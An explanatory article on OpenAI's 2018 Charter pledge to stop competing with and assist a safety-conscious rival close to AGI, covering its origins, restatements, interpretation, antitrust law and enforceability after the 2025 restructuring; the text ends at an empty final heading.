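# OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, a rival close to AGI

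## What does the pledge say, and why was it written?

In April 2018, OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, published a one-page statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", but gives as an example of a typical "triggering condition" that the other project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

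Many people know this passage as "merge and assist". The Charter has no mention of merging, though, and *assist clause* is the closer description.

OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory when it made the pledge. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, given to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives in June 2018, co-founder Greg Brockman described it as "a non-profit artificial intelligence development organization" with three arms, working on capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety and policy. He also repeated the Charter's definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is about performance at work, so a system could meet it without being conscious, although some early press coverage of the Charter discussed sentient machines.

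OpenAI's Charter has four headings. Under the first, "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for everyone's good, and says its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. The assist clause comes under the second, "Long-term safety", right after a commitment to do the research that would make AGI safe. The third heading is "Technical leadership", and the fourth, "Cooperative orientation", covers working with other institutions and publishing research.

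The pledge follows from how OpenAI defined success, though it would make little sense for an ordinary company. OpenAI's Charter says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI intends to try building AGI itself, but will also consider the "mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". By that definition, OpenAI would succeed if another laboratory built AGI safely and everyone benefited, and would fail if it won a reckless race that ended in disaster. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a 2025 appeal to preserve the nonprofit's control over OpenAI's business, quotes the same sentence of the Charter. It also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying in 2020 that a successful OpenAI might capture an almost unlimited share of future wealth, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

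### The race, and the wish to lead it

OpenAI says it made the pledge because it feared late-stage AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

Suppose two laboratories are each about a year from AGI. While one spends time checking whether its system is safe, the other may finish first. So each has a reason to check less than it would if it were alone, and the reason gets stronger as the gap between them narrows. Even a leader that wants to be careful risks losing its lead while a rival is close behind. If the rival stops competing, the leader can take time for safety checks without that risk, and it can do more safety work in that time if the rival also helps.

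The pledge removes only one competitor, so a third laboratory that has made no such promise can still put pressure on the leader. The pledge would help most if only two laboratories were competing, or if several had made the same promise.

Under the next heading, OpenAI argues that to affect how AGI changes society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocating safety and good policy would not be enough. But each advance by a leading laboratory gives its rivals a reason to hurry, so trying to lead adds to the race that the assist clause is supposed to ease.

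OpenAI can reconcile leading with assisting a rival by leading early and yielding later. Leading early would also make its later help more useful, since a laboratory far behind would have little to offer the project it joined. If the two goals conflict, the wording favours the pledge to assist, because OpenAI presents leadership as something it needs in order to be effective, while the mission can succeed through somebody else's work.

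The pledge would still be hard to keep. The argument for staying in front is strongest when AGI is close and influence over it matters most, which is when the clause would require OpenAI to stop competing. A laboratory that has spent years and a lot of money on leading will also be inclined to think that it still leads, or that the rival is not careful enough to deserve help.

### Where the clause came from

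The earliest reasoning on record is in an email exchange from 31 January 2018, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Elon Musk, a co-founder, wrote to Brockman, Altman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that night with a plan that included how OpenAI should behave in a close contest. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He said OpenAI should convey a "better red than dead" outlook (a Cold War slogan for preferring defeat to annihilation) and make clear that it would not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race" to build safe AGI.

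Brockman's email raised the Charter's worry about a late race two months before the Charter appeared. His line that OpenAI's fiduciary duty should be to humanity is also in the Charter, nearly unchanged. The email doesn't mention helping the winner, however, so the idea of assisting a rival, rather than just declining to race, must have come from somewhere else or come later. The email also shows a motive besides safety. Brockman put these points under the heading "Moral high ground", called it "our biggest tool", and listed what OpenAI had to do to keep it. A reputation for putting safety before victory was useful to a small laboratory with a much richer competitor.

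According to the same email, Brockman wanted custom AI hardware and a massive data centre within three years, and a staff that would grow from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. OpenAI's leaders were planning to move much faster while they were working out when they would stop, a tension also present in the Charter.

On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the Charter, to be released the following week, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. The assist clause in that draft differs from the published one only in minor details, such as a numeral for "two". Other parts changed before publication. The draft defined AGI by "economically-valuable creative work", and OpenAI later dropped "creative", which widened the range of work that counts.

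The best-known account of the clause's origin is Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman and OpenAI, published in *The New Yorker* in April 2026. They drew on more than 200 pages of private notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before leaving in 2020 to co-found Anthropic, now one of its chief rivals. According to Tech Brew's summary, the notes show that Amodei argued for the clause. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, the magazine reports that Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands in 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft. The list had "the preservation of the merge-and-assist clause at the very top". Altman agreed, but the final deal let Microsoft block mergers.

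The notes may be biased, since they are one participant's record and that participant now runs a company that might one day ask for OpenAI's help under the clause. They are still decent evidence that Amodei cared about the clause more than about any other safeguard in 2019. They are weaker evidence about who came up with it, because a person can argue for a clause, and later fight to keep it, even if it was someone else's idea.

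OpenAI described the Charter as a group effort, with feedback from many people inside and outside the organisation. Sutskever said in The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) that there was little precedent for building an organisation that aimed to make the long-term impact of these technologies go well, and that OpenAI had worked with other institutions so that the principles "felt right not just to us but to others in the community". Amodei was probably a leading advocate of the assist clause, but there isn't enough evidence to call Amodei its author.

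### A public promise, often repeated

gentic.news' *New Yorker Investigation Reveals OpenAI's Secret 'Merge & Assist' Clause* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, told readers that the magazine had uncovered a secret pledge. That is wrong. The new material in the investigation was Amodei's role and the quarrel over the Microsoft deal. The clause itself had been on OpenAI's website since 2018, and the press noticed it at once: The Next Web described it on 10 April of that year. Its summary overshot, since it had OpenAI discontinuing its research altogether if another company seemed to be on the verge of AGI. The Charter has OpenAI stop competing, which could leave its researchers as busy as before on somebody else's project.

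OpenAI went on to restate the promise at least three times in the next five years, and the wording shifted.

OpenAI first restated the pledge in March 2019, when it set up a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take investment and pay capped returns. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2019), Brockman and Sutskever cited the Charter and said OpenAI was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization" to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. This is a likely source of the "merge" in the clause's nickname. "Willing to" is softer than the Charter's "commit to", and merging is only one of the forms that assistance could take. But Brockman and Sutskever were more direct than the Charter about the financial consequences, warning that a merger might mean "reduced or zero payouts to investors".

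In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), an essay on its strategy, OpenAI listed the clause, along with the cap on returns and the nonprofit's control, among the features of its structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. The essay describes the clause as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". That could mean helping only with a rival's safety work, whereas under the Charter OpenAI would assist the whole project. The essay also defines AGI more loosely, as AI systems "generally smarter than humans".

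A few weeks later OpenAI quoted the original clause in full, in a footnote to the system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The system card describes the new model's risks and what OpenAI had done about them. The footnote is in a section on what OpenAI called acceleration risk, the danger that releasing GPT-4 would set off "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", spread bad norms and hasten AGI. OpenAI gave this danger as one reason it spent six months on safety work before the launch.

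OpenAI had also recruited forecasters with good track records to estimate how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI published these forecasts when it released the model, without waiting the further six months. It added that quiet publicity has limited effect when a capability is new and easy for people to try. On a single page of the system card, OpenAI quoted its promise to step out of a late race and acknowledged that GPT-4 might speed the race up. The clause did not forbid the release, because it concerns a rival who is close to AGI. But the episode shows that the pressure to stay at the cutting edge was affecting OpenAI well before any such rival had appeared.

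### The other "AGI clause"

The pledge is separate from the "AGI clause" that was in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft. That clause was meant to end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it from July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

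OpenAI and Microsoft needed a firmer test for AGI than the Charter's because a great deal of money depended on when it was achieved. According to documents that the news site The Information reported in December 2024, they had agreed that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. On 27 April 2026, the companies announced new terms. Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

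The two clauses are easy to confuse because both depend on AGI and both come up in accounts of the 2019 Microsoft deal. Microsoft's clause would have taken effect when OpenAI itself reached AGI, and it determined who could profit from OpenAI's technology afterwards. The assist clause takes effect earlier, when another developer is close to AGI, and it concerns what OpenAI does next. The $100 billion test never applied to the assist clause, and the April 2026 contract changes did not repeal it.

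## When would the pledge apply, and what would OpenAI have to do?

OpenAI published the assist clause without a test, a judge or a procedure, though its dealings with Microsoft do include tests for AGI. OpenAI itself therefore decides whether a rival qualifies, and the rival has a say only in the terms of the help. Felstead (2025) answers the common worry that OpenAI will shift the goalposts by saying that "no goalposts exist" (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a paper on US antitrust law).

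That is a little harsh, because the wording does exclude some rivals. But almost every phrase can be read narrowly or broadly, and in a close case, whether OpenAI had to act would depend on which reading was used.

### Which rivals would qualify?

The Charter refers to a "project", so a government programme or a university consortium could qualify as well as a company. The project has to be "value-aligned", a term that here describes the organisation, although AI researchers usually call a system aligned when its goals match what people want. On a narrow reading, the organisation would have to share OpenAI's own commitments, including a primary duty to humanity, and hardly any company with shareholders could meet that standard. On a broad reading, the project would only have to not intend to harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", the uses of AI that OpenAI says it will avoid enabling.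 The broad reading fits the clause's purpose better, since the narrow one leaves almost nobody to assist. On either reading, OpenAI alone decides whether a competitor qualifies, and it has commercial reasons to doubt that competitor's motives.

"Safety-conscious" could describe a project's attitude or its conduct. A laboratory might qualify by taking the risks seriously and employing people to work on them, or, on a stricter reading, it might have to show that it would delay a system that failed its safety tests. OpenAI has no duty under the clause towards a careless leader and could keep racing it, even though that is the most dangerous kind of race. Excluding careless leaders makes some sense, because helping a reckless project finish might cause the disaster that the clause is meant to prevent.

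OpenAI again decides, but the rival holds most of the evidence. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's models. Felstead cites this exercise as a precedent for cooperation, but it is also a way for one laboratory to check another's safety work. However, they tested only publicly released models, and a rival close to AGI would probably not yet have released its most important model.

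### How would anyone know that a rival was close?

The only guide to what "comes close" means is the Charter's example of a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI wrote only that a "typical" condition "might be" this one. Read broadly, that wording lets OpenAI treat a rival with a 30% chance as close enough, or decline to act on one with a 60% chance. If the example is read narrowly, as a threshold, a rival with a 45% chance doesn't count.

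Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI employee, quoted the clause in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, to show that OpenAI understood the danger of a race. A commenter asked how OpenAI would know that the chance of AGI within two years had passed 50%, and added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, seemed to think this was hard. Someone replied that if the clause exists to prevent a race, OpenAI could skip the forecast and apply the clause when it would otherwise decide to start racing, since it can presumably interpret its own decisions. The reply ended "Right? Right?", so its author may not have been fully convinced.

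The suggestion has some merit, because OpenAI knows its own plans far better than it knows a rival's odds. But a company may never make a single decision to race. It can shorten a test and bring forward a launch, each for a defensible reason, and be racing by the end of the year. Hilton's post had no method for estimating the odds either. In March 2026, Hilton added a warning that many of the post's claims about OpenAI no longer held.

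Part of the difficulty is that the Charter's definition of AGI doesn't specify whether "most" work means most tasks, jobs or wages. A system that beat people at nearly all office work but no manual work could meet the definition by one of these measures but not another.

Even with an agreed definition, the estimate would be a forecast of something that has never happened. Two honest forecasters could give estimates of 40% and 60% from the same evidence, and OpenAI would have to act on the 60% estimate but not the 40% one. No one could tell from the outcome who was right, since AGI could easily fail to arrive even if 60% was a sound forecast.

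The best evidence about a rival's progress is also private, and asking for it carries a legal risk. Felstead warns that competitors who exchange commercially sensitive material, such as projected release dates, may coordinate without a formal agreement. An independent panel could look at both laboratories' evidence and report only whether the rival's chance of success had passed one half. OpenAI would have to set up the panel and get the rival to agree to it well before OpenAI needed the answer.

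### Two worked examples

The remaining condition is that the rival comes close "before we do". On a narrow reading, the rival must be more likely than OpenAI to finish first. On a broad reading, the rival only has to be close while OpenAI has not yet finished. OpenAI would have to compare its own prospects, which it knows well, with what is mostly a guess about the rival's.

Suppose that three rivals each have a 25% chance of building AGI first within two years, OpenAI has a 15% chance, and there is a 10% chance that nobody builds it in that time. AGI is then 90% likely within two years, and a rival is 75% likely to get there first. OpenAI would be the least likely of the four to win the kind of late race that the Charter describes, but the example condition would not require it to stop competing, because no single rival has a better-than-even chance.

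That result depends on what "success" means. The 25% figures are the chances of reaching AGI *first*. If success means reaching AGI within two years, even in second or third place, each rival's chance could be well above 25%. If laboratories tend to reach it within months of one another, all three rivals could have a better-than-even chance at the same time. OpenAI would then have three qualifying projects and no rule for choosing among them, and helping one would mean competing with the other two.

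Now suppose there is one rival, with a 60% chance of success within two years, and OpenAI has a 70% chance. (The figures can add up to more than 100% because both may succeed.) The rival meets the example condition. Whether it is close to building AGI "before" OpenAI is another matter. Assume for simplicity that the two chances are independent and that, if both laboratories succeed, each is equally likely to have been first:

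| Outcome within two years | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 0.6 × 0.7 | 42% |
| Only the rival succeeds | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% |
| Only OpenAI succeeds | 0.4 × 0.7 | 28% |
| Neither succeeds | 0.4 × 0.3 | 12% |

The rival has a 39% chance of being first (18% plus half of 42%), and OpenAI has a 49% chance. So OpenAI would keep competing under the narrow reading of the pledge, but the broad reading would require it to stop and help the rival.

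The purpose of the clause favours the broad reading here, because two laboratories this close together have the strongest reasons to cut safety work. But if the rival has made the same promise, the broad reading would require each laboratory to stop competing and assist the other. The narrow reading requires this only of the laboratory that is behind, so it is more workable, and it is probably also the more natural reading of "before we do". However, it lets OpenAI avoid the pledge by believing that it is slightly ahead, which it could do in good faith when the odds are this uncertain.

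### What would stopping and assisting involve?

If OpenAI found that a rival qualified, it would have to "stop competing". In the narrow version, OpenAI would give up trying to build AGI first but keep selling its existing products. In the broad version, it would leave the market and no longer compete with the rival for customers, chips or researchers. Hua and Belfield (2021), whose *AI & Antitrust* is the fullest legal study of the clause, expect a heavy sacrifice in which a company might "effectively shut down or fundamentally change their business". The concern stated in the Charter is about AGI *development*, which supports the narrow version. OpenAI could do either without anyone's permission. The Charter gives no end date, so if the rival's chance of success fell from 60% to 30% six months after OpenAI stopped, it would be unclear whether OpenAI could start competing again.

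"Assisting" could be as little as sharing safety research, which is how OpenAI's 2023 restatement of the pledge made it sound, or as much as handing over engineers, computing power and the company itself. Assisting also requires the rival's consent. The rival might well refuse because it wants to protect its secrets or doesn't trust a competitor's staff, and OpenAI could then keep only its promise to stop competing.

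OpenAI could comply either by working with the leading company or by acting alone, according to Hua, an antitrust lawyer, and Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, both affiliated with the University of Cambridge. Together, the two companies could do joint research, form a joint venture or merge. Alone, OpenAI could slow its own work, lay off its researchers or reassign them, for example to safety or applied research.

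The unilateral options would fulfil "stop competing", but it is hard to see how they would fulfil "start assisting". OpenAI could partly address this by publishing its safety research for the leader to use. This would be weak assistance, because every other competitor could use the research too, but it would need no agreement with anyone, which is a large legal advantage.

### European law and the catch-22

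Competition law exists to keep rivals competing, so OpenAI's promise in the assist clause to stop competing may conflict with it. In the European Union, the main obstacle is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. The article also applies to American companies if their agreements affect trade in the EU, and Hua and Belfield expect that agreements between leading AI developers would.

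A pledge that a company makes on its own is not an agreement, so the Charter's clause currently falls outside Article 101. Hua and Belfield warn that this could change if rivals responded with matching pledges. In a 2016 container-shipping case, the European Commission took the preliminary view that carriers had breached the article by publicly announcing future price rises, even without direct contact between them. Companies may still adapt to a competitor's announcement, provided that each really decides for itself. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt the clause, but the pledge would calm a race best if several laboratories had made it. If laboratories did reach an understanding, they could breach the law as soon as they reached it, even if none ever had to carry out the promise.

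Working together to carry out the pledge would create a separate legal risk. Hua and Belfield analyse the help as a research agreement between competitors. They find it most likely to break the law when both companies could have built advanced AI alone, they start cooperating when they are close to launching it, and no other viable competitor is left. The legal risk is much lower when neither company could have succeeded alone, because then no competition is lost.

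OpenAI's example condition suggests the risky case, because it delays any agreement until the rival is probably within two years of success, and OpenAI's help would be most useful if OpenAI were also close. Hua and Belfield recommend cooperating as early as possible. An early agreement would reduce competition less, but OpenAI would have to give up its own attempt while the outcome was still very uncertain.

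Companies can defend a restrictive agreement under Article 101(3) if they prove that it brings real benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restrictions are necessary, and that some effective competition survives. The benefit here would be safer AI, which is hard to prove because competition authorities generally assume that competition gives people better products, including safer ones. The companies would need evidence that this race was making AI more dangerous. They would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as more outside auditing, would not be enough. Hua and Belfield think that ordinary cost savings would be easier to demonstrate, so OpenAI would be defending the pledge on efficiency grounds even though its purpose is to benefit humanity.

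The requirement that competition survive leads to what they call a catch-22. The more competition remains after the agreement, the safer the agreement is legally, but the less it does to calm the race. In the example with three rivals at 25% each, OpenAI could join one of them and leave the other two competing. That would be fairly easy to defend, but it would only reduce the race from four competitors to three. If the laboratories at 60% and 70% were the only serious contenders, an agreement between them would end the race, but also all competition to build AGI.

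Hua and Belfield propose reducing the race substantially without eliminating it, which they suspect would happen anyway because some companies would ignore the clause. They also prefer that OpenAI move its researchers to safety work rather than shut down its development. These are sensible ways to lower the legal risk, but a strong company that keeps racing outside the agreement is also the one most likely to defeat its purpose.

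The catch-22 still applies, but one part of their analysis is out of date. They considered whether the help could qualify for a 2010 "block exemption", a set of rules that automatically cleared certain research agreements. Those rules expired on 30 June 2023, and a transitional period for older agreements ended two years later, according to the European Commission's *Block Exemptions* page. The replacement, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), is valid for 12 years.

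The new regulation probably would not protect the assist clause either. Competitors can use it only if their combined market share is under a limit. The limit does not apply to research on products that would create an entirely new demand, but AGI would also replace AI systems that OpenAI and its rivals already sell. The regulation also excludes agreements that limit output or sales, and a promise by OpenAI to hold back its own models could count as one.

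The exemption also requires that all parties have "full access to the final results" of the research, which fits the clause especially badly. The companies may agree that only one of them will sell the product, but in general each must still be able to use the results for further research. So if OpenAI helped a rival to build AGI under this exemption, the rival would have to share the know-how with OpenAI, and a careful rival might have good safety reasons to refuse. Missing the exemption would not make the agreement illegal, but the companies would again face the individual assessment under Article 101, with its catch-22.

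### American law

US law leads to a similar conclusion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that if OpenAI had promised only to stop competing, it might be acting alone, which Section 1 doesn't cover. By also promising to assist, under terms agreed with the rival, it may be entering an agreement to restrict output. Courts usually condemn such agreements without weighing their benefits, though they sometimes make exceptions for unfamiliar arrangements. Felstead says only that the clause *could* raise antitrust issues, because much depends on terms that nobody has written.

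The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats joint research more leniently. Courts must weigh a qualifying venture's good effects against its bad ones, and the companies can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. It might protect OpenAI's researchers when they help a rival, but it would not protect a term in the same contract that kept OpenAI's own models off the market. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, for a limited time and subject to review.

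The pledge's two parts, stopping and assisting, are therefore easier to defend separately than together. OpenAI could try stopping on its own first and negotiating the assistance afterwards. It would have to keep the two steps separate because, as Hua and Belfield point out, under EU law even an exchange with the rival about timing or method could turn a unilateral halt into an agreement.

There is also little official guidance. In 2000 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included a "safety zone" for research when at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. The safety zone would not have covered the example with three rivals, because only two would remain after OpenAI joined one. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. On 23 February 2026 they opened a public inquiry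 into possible new ones, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). CEI, a free-market think tank, responded by asking for explicit protection for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

OpenAI could also ask the Department of Justice for a "business review", in which the department says how it may respond to a company's specific proposal. OpenAI would first need a willing rival and draft terms, and the Charter doesn't say when it would start looking for a rival or drafting terms. A favourable answer would not remove all the risk, because state attorneys-general and private plaintiffs can bring their own antitrust cases.

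## Does the pledge bind OpenAI, and is it still in force?

OpenAI first made the pledge in a public statement, which a company can usually drop with no consequence beyond embarrassment. Since then, OpenAI has put the Charter's principles into a contract, and two state attorneys general have made them a condition of its restructuring. A rival or a member of the public probably still could not enforce the assist clause in court, but a regulator would now likely object if OpenAI abandoned it.

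### A contract that put the Charter above profit

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it needed investors to accept that the business might one day stop competing. It addressed this in the arm's operating agreement, the contract between a limited liability company and its owners. Under that agreement, the company's duties to the mission and to the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain quoted this passage in a letter to the attorneys general in May 2025.

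The assist clause is one of those principles, so the contract gave the pledge some legal force, but the contract probably protected OpenAI more than it constrained OpenAI. If OpenAI had stopped competing, investors who lost money would have had a hard time suing because they had already agreed that profit came second. If OpenAI had refused to stop, hardly anyone would have had both the standing and the motive to complain. The rival was not a party to the contract, and the investors stood to gain from the refusal. The exceptions were the nonprofit, which controlled the for-profit arm and could have given it orders, and the attorneys general who supervise nonprofits.

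### Microsoft's power to block mergers

Microsoft's first investment, a few months later, complicated this. Altman had agreed to Amodei's demand to keep the clause. But according to the *New Yorker* passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei found in June 2019, as the deal was closing, that somebody had added the provision letting Microsoft block mergers. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually made another colleague confirm it to Altman. Altman says he does not remember this.

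Separate evidence shows that Amodei was right about the provision. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, including an internal OpenAI memo from the same month. The memo lists "Major Decisions" that needed approval from the for-profit arm's limited partners, among them changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority, weighted by how much each partner had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money, so nothing on the list could happen without its consent. Musk's side chose the exhibits to support its own case, but the memo is OpenAI's own description of the deal. It doesn't establish what Altman said when Amodei raised the provision.

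The timing also looks bad for OpenAI. In March 2019 it said publicly that it was willing to merge with a suitable organisation, but by the summer it needed Microsoft's permission to do so.

Even so, "eighty per cent" is an exaggeration, since most of the Charter is about other things and the assist clause does not require a merger. OpenAI could have stopped competing and given the leader some research or staff without asking Microsoft, but Microsoft could block the most complete forms of assistance, in which OpenAI joined the rival or wound itself up. Microsoft had also obtained a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and exclusive rights to supply its cloud computing, so a rival that wanted more than advice would probably have had to negotiate with Microsoft. The veto gave an investor with a financial interest in OpenAI's success a say over how fully OpenAI could keep its pledge.

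Microsoft still had these rights in 2025. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the rights covered OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company with a stated public purpose. Wetter also said that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. That may be true of the board, but the conversion could not go ahead without Microsoft.

When the conversion closed on 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced "a new definitive agreement" with Microsoft. The old veto came from the partners' agreement in the earlier for-profit arm, so it may have ended with the conversion, or Microsoft may have negotiated something similar in the new agreement.

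### What the attorneys general required

The assist clause nearly dropped out of OpenAI's structure. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that a public benefit corporation should run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The proposal didn't mention the Charter, so by default the company building the models would have had no connection to the pledge. Five months later, in a letter to California's attorney general defending its plans, OpenAI (2025) cited the Charter as evidence of its "deep commitment to its social mission".

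The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to oppose the restructuring, and each set a condition concerning the Charter for not doing so. Delaware required the PBC to have the same mission as the nonprofit, including "using the principles in the 'OpenAI Charter'" to carry it out, according to the state Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission".

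Read strictly, California's condition requires OpenAI to keep the Charter's web page online, with a description of the page's purpose, while Delaware's requires OpenAI to act on what the page contains. OpenAI might argue that the two conditions are equivalent, or that both are vague, but the Charter mattered to the regulators. A lawyer in the Delaware office told the *Financial Times* that it was "one of the key concessions that we got".

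Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes that remark and gives the most careful public assessment of how the condition affected the pledge. The group concludes that OpenAI "has re-committed" to stopping and assisting. It adds that the promise does not legally bind the PBC, because OpenAI would have had to include it in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which serves as a Delaware company's constitution. The certificate contains the mission but not the assist clause. The group had campaigned against the restructuring and would have liked the pledge to be binding, so its conclusion that the pledge isn't binding carries some weight.

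Under the certificate, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", ignoring shareholders' financial interests. On other matters they may take those interests into account. This could matter a great deal if a rival ever qualified, because the directors would have to ignore shareholders' interests if the decision to stop competing counted as a safety issue.

There is a good argument that honoring the pledge would be a safety decision, since OpenAI put the clause in the Charter's section on safety and justified it on safety grounds. A director who wanted to keep competing could reply that leaving a market is a business decision, like entering one. The attorneys general did not address the point. The distinction would hardly have mattered under the old operating agreement, which put the mission before profit in every kind of decision.

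The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, could carry out part of the pledge through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, which would partly fulfill the promise to "stop competing". But none of the powers that OpenAI and the regulators have listed would let the committee order the PBC to help a rival.

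### Who could enforce what

| Form of commitment | What it contains | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement: the Charter, since 2018 | The whole assist clause | Probably nobody in court |
| Contract: the for-profit arm's operating agreement, until 2025 | The Charter's principles come before profit | The parties, meaning the nonprofit and the investors |
| Constitution: the PBC's certificate of incorporation, since October 2025 | The mission, but not the assist clause | The PBC's shareholders, including the Foundation |
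| Regulators' conditions, since October 2025 | The PBC publishes the Charter and uses its principles | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

The attorneys general are in the best position to act. Under the California memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Attorney General Kathy Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

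But California's agreement is with the nonprofit, not the PBC, so the attorney general would have to work through the Foundation, which appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. Proving a breach would be harder still. A judge can easily tell whether OpenAI has published the Charter, but to show that OpenAI had failed to follow the assist clause, the attorney general would have to prove that a rival met the clause's loosely worded conditions, and OpenAI could dispute every one.

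An indirect route looks more promising, because the Foundation's directors have a legal duty to the mission and the Charter is now an officially recognised guide to what the mission means. Not For Private Gain argues that the mission is clearly about AGI being safe and benefiting everyone, whoever builds it, and that in some circumstances it might require OpenAI not to compete. If so, directors who let OpenAI continue in a dangerous race could breach their duty even though the assist clause isn't binding. A court might not agree, but an attorney general could bring the case without proving that a particular rival had a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI.

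OpenAI may be able to reword the assist clause without notifying regulators. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, so the attorney general would hear in advance about most mergers with a rival. It must also give notice of any change to the mission in the "PBC Delaware charter", but that phrase appears to mean the certificate of incorporation, not the Charter that contains the assist clause. The California Attorney General also agreed to the Charter "as published at" a web address. Rewriting the clause would break the agreement if that means the text of October 2025, but the agreement gives the wording little protection if it means whatever OpenAI has on the page. Delaware is entitled to notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which may or may not include edits to the Charter.

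Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. Not For Private Gain has called on OpenAI to publish any information on how it would carry out the pledge, and the regulators could ask for it at these meetings.

The Foundation could also act without waiting for a regulator, since it appoints the PBC's board. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval for any sale of its material assets and any "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually includes mergers in which the existing owners lose control. If the Foundation wanted OpenAI to join a rival, it could appoint directors who agreed and then approve the deal, subject to antitrust law and any rights Microsoft and other shareholders have.

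However, most of the people who would make that decision have a conflict of interest, because they also sit on the PBC's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which advocates published in October 2026, counts only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not. The Foundation also received a 26% stake in the PBC, then worth about $130 billion, and will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this financial interest gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed. It would also give the Foundation a reason to doubt that any rival deserved OpenAI's help.

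If the directors decided to keep the pledge, investors who objected would struggle to remove them. Shareholders can dismiss PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a dismissal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to be voted in favour. Microsoft held 27% after the restructuring, so the other investors could not dismiss a director without its support.

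Musk, who donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, sued over its turn to profit, seeking to hold it to its founding purpose. After a three-week trial in 2026, the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

### Did OpenAI delete the pledge in April 2026?

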